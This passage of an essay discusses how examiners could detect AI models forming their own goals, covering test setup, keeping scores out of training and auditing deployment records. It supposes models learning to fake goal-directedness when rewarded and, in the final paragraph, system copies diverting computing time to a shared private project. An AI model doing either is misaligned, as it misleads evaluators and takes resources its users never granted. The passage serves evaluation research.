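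Even an empty opening message can influence whether a model appears to set its own goals. Software has to start the model and keep it running, and a model trained to be helpful may treat silence as a request to find something useful to do. A model that does nothing might have no goals, or it might have learned that assistants should wait for instructions. The examiner can vary the messages and compare the results, but every run will have some starting conditions.

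Scoring the test would also cause a problem. If developers rewarded models for doing well, having a goal of their own would become another assigned task, and models would learn to appear to have one. The examiner would therefore have to keep the results out of training. The examiner would also have to record what each model did, as a zoologist does with animals, rather than rank the models as ARC Prize does.

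Assessors could also look for goal-setting in the records of systems in ordinary use. They would search for actions that no user requested and that served no assigned task, then check whether the same goal appeared in unrelated jobs. A single odd action is probably a mistake. But if one copy of a system books travel, another checks invoices, and both keep setting aside computing time for the same private project, that goal is unlikely to have come from the user's prompt or the score for the job.
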